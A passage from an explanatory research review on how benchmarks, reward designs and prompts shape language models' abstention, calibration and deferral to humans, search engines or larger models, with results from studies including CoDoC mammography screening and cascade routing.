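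Kalai and colleagues then checked ten influential tests from four leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an abstention may well score lower than a false statement.

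Some newer tests, such as AA-Omniscience, deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more of them will be enough while most prominent tests still reward guessing, so they want the existing tests to change.

### Putting the penalty in the question

A model cannot adjust its guessing to a penalty it isn't told about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the marking rule in the question. A rubric can either penalize errors or reward abstaining. For example, a rubric that rewards abstaining might give 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns the reward into a penalty for errors, with scores of 1, 0 and −3. Under both versions, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

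They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, called the "check" here. The model answers twice, then judges whether the responses are consistent. If they are, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question.

| Model | Rule stated in the question? | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1, with check |
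|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| | Yes | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| | Yes | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| | Yes | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| | Yes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no penalty, the score is the share of correct answers. When the question didn't include the rule, the check lowered each model's share of correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. It also lowered the share of errors by 10 to 32 points, but accuracy doesn't measure that reduction, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

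Under open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, the rule forbade abstaining, so the model instead picked the better of its two responses. The improvement at that penalty therefore shows the value of a second attempt, not of abstention.

Stating a penalty of 1 also raised every model's score without the check. Grok 4 gained the most, rising from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

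The experiment shows that a change in marking can reveal that a method is useful. It did not involve training any model under the new marking, so it does not show whether developers who adopted open rubrics would get models that abstain better in ordinary use, where people seldom state a penalty.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model that abstains more under an open rubric may be applying the threshold or just reacting to a prompt that mentions abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these explanations in a study of 12 versions of four open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), saved at different stages of post-training.

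Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues' rubric and sometimes added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the rate (−0.8 percentage points). Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a stricter threshold.

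Other wordings also had large effects. The abstention rate was 9% when the prompt used the same threshold of 0.75 but asked for a reply of a few words, and 55% when it set no threshold but allowed the reply "I don't know".

A model that applied the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being correct would never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one. One version was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions, and the average was 13.5%. Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it, and asked whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

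The extra line also suppressed correct answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the released version of OLMo 3, one of the four models, abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When required to guess, it was right on 32% of those, so it had withheld about 155 correct answers. Some of these may have been lucky guesses that deserved low confidence, but applying a threshold outside the models, to corrected P(True) scores, let them answer 46% of the questions on average, with 71% accuracy. This external rule was not reliably better, though. When the correction was made on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the rule did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than abstaining on every question.

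A high abstention rate under an open rubric is therefore not evidence that a small open model is following the rubric. Eight other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters gave a similar result, with abstention changing by −0.6 to +4.8 points between the two thresholds.

It is unclear whether the same is true of the largest models. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, while Moon's small models failed to do so on a similar set of questions. In three model families, the larger model also responded more to a stated probability. But Wang and colleagues found that large commercial models hardly responded to a stated penalty. Repeating Moon's test on current models, varying the answer format and the threshold separately, would help settle the question.

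### Penalties as training rewards

The same scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the responses that earn more.

Many such training methods sample several responses to a question and reward each one relative to the others. Terven and colleagues point out that the penalty for errors then has no direct effect on learning until the model abstains in some samples and answers in others. Suppose the model answers in all eight samples and is correct in four. At a threshold of 0.85, their scoring rule gives 0.15 for a correct answer and −0.85 for an error, and at 0.65 it gives 0.35 and −0.65. At both thresholds, a correct answer scores 0.57 above the average of the other seven, and a wrong one scores 0.57 below.

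Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in twelve runs, at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. The table shows the results on trivia questions, averaged over both test thresholds. The last row shows the results for the separate checker described earlier, which left the answering model unchanged.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
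| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | −0.141 |
| Trained with a fixed penalty | 31.9% | 14.4% | 53.7% | −0.027 |
| Trained with a penalty that follows the threshold | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% | +0.009 |
| Separate checker | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | +0.042 |

Training with a penalty that varied with the threshold removed most of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. The checker gave more correct answers and fewer errors. Its three training runs took under two hours of computing time in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

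It's uncertain whether tying the penalty to the threshold helped. Models trained this way did better than models trained with a fixed penalty in two pairs of runs and worse in the third. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by about 2 percentage points with either kind of penalty, so tying the penalty to the threshold had not made the models more responsive to it.

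Like the checker, all the reinforcement-learning variants did worse than always abstaining on questions people had typed into a search engine. The variant with the matching penalty answered only 10% of these questions, and almost half of its answers were wrong by strict marking.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They drew a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It even declined problems at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. It also often scored below a model trained in the ordinary way.

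Moon trained OLMo 3 by direct imitation instead of rewards. The training examples gave an answer only if the model's corrected P(True) score exceeded the stated threshold, which was 0.5 or 0.9. After training, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a laxer threshold it had not seen before. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and it withheld about 95% of the correct answers whose scores were high enough to give them. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered from 1% to over 90%. The model had evidently learned to react to particular prompts.

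Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly put the answer rates in the right order, and the original recipe worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. So the failure may come from this recipe rather than from training in general.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A different approach is to let the model always answer, train it to state an accurate confidence, and apply the threshold afterwards. This requires a reward that is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

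reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

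The expected reward in the first row is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. In general, if the true chance is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q². It is highest at q = p, where it equals p².

Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A reward for calibration alone would not encourage this, since the model described earlier, which is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, would earn the full reward. With the combined reward, that model earns 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average.

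Some proper scoring rules can still reward a deliberate error over an honest attempt. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that accurately stated 60% confidence would expect a score of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07, less than the 0 it could get from a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the correctness reward with a scoring rule works when the rule's values are bounded and the weight is suitable.

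They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions. Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.2%.

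Accuracy on familiar questions therefore fell by less than one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers tested a variant in which the model first learned to imitate written analyses of uncertainty. This variant had the best calibration on unfamiliar subjects, but its accuracy on them dropped to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. A separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did nearly as well, but it required running a second model. Its ECE was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones.

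After their first design failed, Wu and colleagues derived the same reward as Damani and colleagues in a different way. They imagined applying every possible threshold t from 0 to 1 to the model's stated confidence q. At each threshold, the model answers only if q is at least t. An answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and an abstention scores 2t − 1. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. This reward in effect trains the model for every threshold at once, without requiring it to read one from the prompt.

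On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model was correct 39.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.90, up from 0.79 with ordinary training. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer in 78% of cases, so it withheld correct answers in at most 22%.

On SimpleQA, without further training, the same model had an AUROC of 0.70, up from 0.56 before training, although it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The model's confidence ranked its answers better than before, but its calibration error was still 0.46. This was similar to the error of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro only because that model was also badly overconfident.

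### Rewards for saying what is missing

"I don't know" is more useful if the model also explains what it would need to answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, made this explanation part of the reward for questions that have no answer because they omit a fact, rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows.

| Response | Question is answerable | Question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
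| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | – | 1 |

A second model compares the explanation with a reference. Every response can also earn one point for following the required format, so this point doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

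Suppose a model would have a 50% chance of solving a problem if the problem were answerable, and let u be the probability that it is unanswerable. Answering has an expected reward of 0.5(1 − u), and abstaining with the right explanation has an expected reward of u − (1 − u). Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when u is above 0.6. If the model can't identify what is missing, this threshold rises to 0.83, so the reward favours abstention more when the model can identify the flaw.

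Liang and colleagues' reward also has a serious limitation. On an answerable question, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention loses a point, so a model that recognises the question as answerable but has no idea of the answer does best by guessing. The reward therefore strengthens the original incentive to guess when a model lacks knowledge.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, first on worked examples drawn from parts of AbstentionBench and then with the reward. On a test drawn largely from the same parts, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the model gave the right explanation 55.1% of the time. It wrongly said "I don't know" to 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%. When they removed the penalty for this mistake, the rate rose to 36.2%.

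Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, partly because the model practised mathematics. A version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5% and wrongly abstained only 0.5% of the time, but it almost never abstained when it should have. Compared with that version, the model that learned to abstain answered about 10 percentage points fewer of the answerable questions correctly.

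Abstention may not need so much training data. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) trained reasoning models on one problem, about the price of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. Ten small updates moved each model's token probabilities towards those it produced when prompted to abstain from unanswerable questions. The training used no reward or answer key.

After training, Qwen3-4B correctly handled 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, including questions about history and science. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and wrongful abstention rose from 0% to 3.2%. Restoring the missing rate to the payphone problem used in training removed the benefit, so the model was responding to the gap and not to arithmetic practice. The payphone problem worked unusually well, though. Training on six other problems gave overall accuracies of 67% to 84%,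 compared with 87% for the payphone problem and 67% without training.

The model could probably already detect missing information, and the intervention made it act on what it detected. Such a small intervention could hardly have taught the model to detect it, and this explanation fits the earlier evidence from probes. The intervention is less likely to help when a question looks complete but the model doesn't know the answer.

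### Prompts without training

Users of commercial models usually can't retrain them. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention with a prompt. It asks for a confidence score, states payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

The researchers asked the model for a best guess after every abstention, to count the correct answers lost by abstaining. They compared I-CALM with a prompt that simply allowed "I don't know", and with a threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answered as many questions as it did with I-CALM. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many little-known subjects.

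| Model | Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| | Confidence threshold | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70.4% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| | Confidence threshold | 70.6% | 33.0% | 85.2% |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
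| Llama-3-8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| | Confidence threshold | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

I-CALM lowered the error rate among answers by 12 to 18 percentage points compared with a plain question, but it also withheld 12% to 20% of the answers that the models would have got right. It did clearly better than the confidence threshold for Llama, barely better for Gemini and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini. Simply allowing "I don't know" had very different effects across the models, and led Llama to abstain on almost every question.

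Under the announced payoffs, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means the model's confidence, p, must be above 70%. None of the three models was right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, so all three would have scored higher by always abstaining. GPT-5 mini, for example, was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, which earns 0.29 points per answer, compared with 0.4 for abstaining.

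A test with extreme payoffs suggests that the models weren't calculating expected payoffs. In a version without the principles, GPT-5 mini kept 90.0% of its correct answers. Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 should have made it answer only when it was over 99% sure, but it kept 90.6%. With a reward of 40 for abstaining, far more than any answer could earn, it still kept 67.7%. A prompt can therefore make a model more cautious, but its numbers don't set a dependable threshold for answering.

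### Rewards based on an old answer key

None of these studies reports separate results for facts that changed after the model's training cutoff. They used mathematics, trivia, reading passages and questions with missing information, and marked factual answers against a fixed key. The gap matters because training against a fixed key would keep rewarding the old answer after a fact changes.

In the earlier example of fast-changing facts, 95% of a model's answers match a key from its training cutoff, but only 61% are still correct two years later. The table shows the expected reward for this example under Damani and colleagues' formula.

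| Stated confidence | Reward with the old key | Reward with the current key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Training with the old key pushes the model towards 95% confidence and penalises the lower confidence that would now be accurate. Penalising wrong answers doesn't fix this if the old key still determines which answers are wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Answering every question then earns an average of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 points per question by the old key, but loses an average of 0.56 by the current one. Abstaining would be better by the current key, but training with the old key would teach the model to answer.

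Grading with an up-to-date answer key helps only partly, because the key also goes out of date once training ends. Developers could use the delay between collecting a model's training text and rewarding its answers. If they graded questions about office holders or guidelines with a key from after the text was collected, high confidence about such facts would earn less reward, and the model might learn to be less sure of the kinds of fact that tend to change. It still couldn't learn which particular facts will change next, such as which coach will leave.

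## When should a question be passed to a person or another system?

When a system abstains, someone usually still has to decide. A doctor has to treat the patient, and a judge has to grant or refuse bail. Deferral means passing the question to a person or another system. Whether this helps depends on who or what would answer instead, so the model's confidence alone isn't enough to decide when to defer.

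Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is very inaccurate on melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide them itself.

### The deferral rule

Let m be the model's chance of being correct on a question, e the other party's chance, and c the cost of asking. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the system should defer when

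e − c > m.

The table applies the rule with a cost of 0.05.

| Model (m) | Expert (e) | Expert less cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Keep the question |

A confidence threshold of 0.75 would get both cases wrong. It would keep the question at 0.90 and pass on the one at 0.60.

The choice at 0.60 assumes that someone has to answer. If abstaining is allowed and an error loses three points, neither the model nor the expert is accurate enough to justify an answer, so the system should abstain. A larger penalty for errors also makes it more worthwhile to ask the expert. If an error loses L points, deferring is better than answering when e − m > c/(1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 0.05, the expert needs to be only 1.25 percentage points more accurate than the model, instead of 5 when L = 0.

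Madras and colleagues proved that deferral reduces to ordinary abstention when the other party is equally reliable on every case. If an expert has a 0.97 chance of being right on every case, and the penalty for deferring is still 0.05, the system should defer whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.92. This is a fixed threshold, much like Chow's rule. Real experts are better at some cases than others, so the system has to estimate e, the expert's chance of being right, for each case.

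### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues called their approach "learning to defer". Training requires examples that include the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The researchers suggest that the expert answers could come from many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

Expert answers are expensive to collect. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested whether a small number would be enough. Their model sorted pictures into ten classes, and only 5,000 of the 55,000 training pictures had human answers. They used these answers to train a predictor of human mistakes, which they applied to the remaining pictures. The combined system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the simulated human alone. The model classified 52% of the pictures itself and got 99.2% of those right.

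A simpler method trains the model and a predictor of the expert's accuracy separately, then compares their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the cases form two groups, the model can only separate classes with a straight line, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone fits one line to both groups and may do badly on each. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

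In 200 simulated versions of this problem, training the two together raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only with a setting that made the model ignore the correct labels of cases the expert got right. With less extreme settings, joint training did no better than separate training. Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training pictures and an expert who knew half the classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

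Training works by small adjustments, but the number of errors a system makes changes in jumps, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can choose. For each training case,

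loss = −log(probability of the correct answer) − E × log(probability of deferring),

where E is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The model's probabilities for all the answers and for deferring add up to 1. Over many similar cases, the average loss is lowest when the model gives its best answer a probability of m/(1 + e) and deferring a probability of e/(1 + e). Both have the same denominator, so the system defers when e is at least m. The cost of asking is zero here.

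| Model (m) | Expert (e) | Probability of best answer | Probability of deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.49 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Answer |

The loss that Madras and colleagues used lacks this guarantee when extended to many classes. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on images, it produced a system that never deferred. The loss on the model's own answers fell towards zero during training, while the loss on the expert's answers stayed the same, so deferring always looked worse.

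A penalty for asking an expert is easy to add. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β. A designer can then set α for the harm of an expert's error and β for the price of the expert's time separately.

Combining a model with a fair expert can still produce an unfair system. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was 90% accurate at identifying hateful and offensive tweets, whoever wrote them. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other tweets. When the model was trained separately and could defer to this expert, the gap grew to 45 points, although the expert's own gap was only 3.

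### Choosing between an AI reading and a clinician's

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model because a company owns it or regulators approved it in a fixed form. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC for this situation (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). CoDoC learns from past cases that record the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right, and defers to the clinician when the estimate favours them.

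The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each mammogram there, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC could use the AI's reading or defer to this process.

| Method | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Human double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
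| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting that reduced false alarms also cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false alarms at 25%, although the rates in the table imply about 20%. In a US data set with a different AI model, CoDoC detected as many cancers as the radiologists and correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. But that test included only about 30 cancers.

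The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where the task was to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems. It didn't help the two most accurate systems, so the researchers checked whether any confidence-based rule could. They fitted a very flexible rule to the test cases themselves, which should give unrealistically good results, but it barely improved on the AI alone. Those two systems were more accurate than the radiologists, and the researchers couldn't tell from the systems' scores which cases the radiologists would have read better.

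These results come from past readings. No clinician received a case from CoDoC, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as "hypothetical". Clinicians might read differently if they knew the AI had been unsure, or if they saw only difficult cases.

Later studies tested AI in working screening programmes, under different rules for its use. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Human readers finished their usual reading without seeing the AI's output. The AI recommended recall in 1,345 cases where the readers had not, and people then reviewed those cases again. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that the usual process had found. The study also estimated, from a simulation, that AI could cut the reading workload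 by up to 31%.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. HealthDay (2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the control group. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that they detected 29% more cancers.

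A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, whereas CoDoC let the AI decide many cases alone. MASAI therefore supports using AI to choose which cases get a second reading, but doesn't show that AI can safely replace the first reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, likewise finds good support for AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

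### Passing a question to a larger model

A system can also pass questions to another language model. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a more expensive model if confidence is low. A router instead selects a model before any model answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade has to run the cheap model on every question, and several times per question if it measures confidence by repeated sampling. A router avoids this expense but has to select a model without seeing an answer.

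Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from eight models and tested them on five sets of questions. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and an improvement of at most 0.43 points in the others.

Part of the explanation is that some questions are hard for every model. Low confidence in the small model then identifies questions that the large one will also get wrong. Bouchard derived a formula for how much better it is to escalate the least confident answers than to escalate the same number at random. For two models, averaged over all possible rates of escalation, the gain in accuracy is

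a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − 0.5),

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. Both AUROCs concern the small model's confidence. A₁ measures how well it predicts whether the small model is right, and A₂ how well it predicts whether the large model would be right.

Suppose the small model is 60% accurate, the large one is 80% accurate, and A₁ is 0.80. If the small model's confidence does not predict whether the large model is correct, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If A₂ is 0.75, the gain falls to 3.2 points, although the small model's confidence predicts its own errors just as well. A good AUROC for the small model's own answers is therefore not enough to make a cascade worthwhile.

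Comparing the two models' confidence follows the deferral rule more closely. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) compared the confidence of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that calibrating the scores first gave better accuracy when the small model handled the same share of questions. Some scores can't guide the choice. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), uncertainty measured from token probabilities was close to zero for both correct and incorrect answers, so no threshold could separate them.

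### Passing a question to a search engine

Passing a question to a search engine can work better than passing it to a larger model if the answer has changed since both models' training cutoffs. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when commercial models choose to search. They wrote 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and 200 about widely known facts. Each question included "not enough information" as an answer option.

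GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the others. With search available, both got 83% of the news questions right, compared with 37% for GPT-5 mini and 24% for Grok 4 Fast without it.

Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those correctly. It abstained on 90 of the remaining 152. Abstaining was better than giving wrong answers, but a search would probably have found the correct answers.

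Whether the models searched depended partly on the question's wording. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, rewarding a search that led to a correct answer and penalising most failures to search. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on these questions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. A model may therefore be less likely to search when asked "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" than when the question says "current coach".

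These models date from 2024 and 2025, and each answered each question only once per condition. Newer models may search more. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of how AI agents use business websites, cites an estimate that leading models search on about nine in ten questions that depend on recent information.

Low confidence is a poor trigger for such searches because, as Elbadry and colleagues found, it misses most outdated answers.

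### When the expert is also out of date

A person may hold the same outdated belief as the model. A doctor who trained when beta-blockers were routine after a heart attack may recommend them for the same reason as a model trained on old guidelines. Passing the question to that doctor would take extra time without correcting the error.

Old records of accuracy can hide this problem. In the earlier example, 20% of facts change each year. At the training cutoff, the model is right 95% of the time and an expert 97%. The table shows what happens two years later, using invented figures for the costs and for the current source's accuracy.

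| Who answers | Recorded accuracy | Accuracy now | Cost | Accuracy now, less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Expert who hasn't kept up | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Expert who has kept up | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Current official source | – | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

A system that relied on the old records would compare 0.95 for the model with 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 for the expert, and would keep every question. That was the correct choice at the cutoff. Two years later, the system should consult the official source or an expert who has kept up, but the old records don't show which experts have done so.

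People's accuracy also changes over much shorter periods. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of normal mammograms early in the morning but only 71.7% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues trained a deferral system to use the time and the expert's recent results. The system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% with a simulated expert based on a real person whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through a session.

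Most of that gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Removing all feedback on the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. Guideline revisions follow no such pattern, so a system would depend much more on feedback to notice that an expert had fallen behind. It receives feedback only on the cases it defers, and someone has to check the expert's answers against an up-to-date answer key. Mou and colleagues also assume that the correct answers stay fixed, so their results don't show how well the method handles outdated beliefs.

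Checking a current source avoids relying on anyone's memory, but the model still has to use what it finds. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two open models on invented updates and found that they sometimes chose the obsolete fact over the new one. A football club's website is probably enough to establish who coaches the team, but a question about a revised treatment guideline may require both the current document and a doctor who can judge whether it applies to the patient.

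### When people see the model's answer first

The deferral rule treats the expert's accuracy as independent of the model's answer. In practice, people who check a model's answer often see it before forming their own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how this affects people's judgement in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

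Every participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model almost always got wrong. Some participants had no AI advice. Others could request it or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically. In three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know".

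| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: on request, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: on request, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: on request, payment reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
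| 4: shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: shown automatically, payment reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave fewer correct answers, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. Yet their average confidence in experiment 2 rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 without payment and from 38 to 74 with it.

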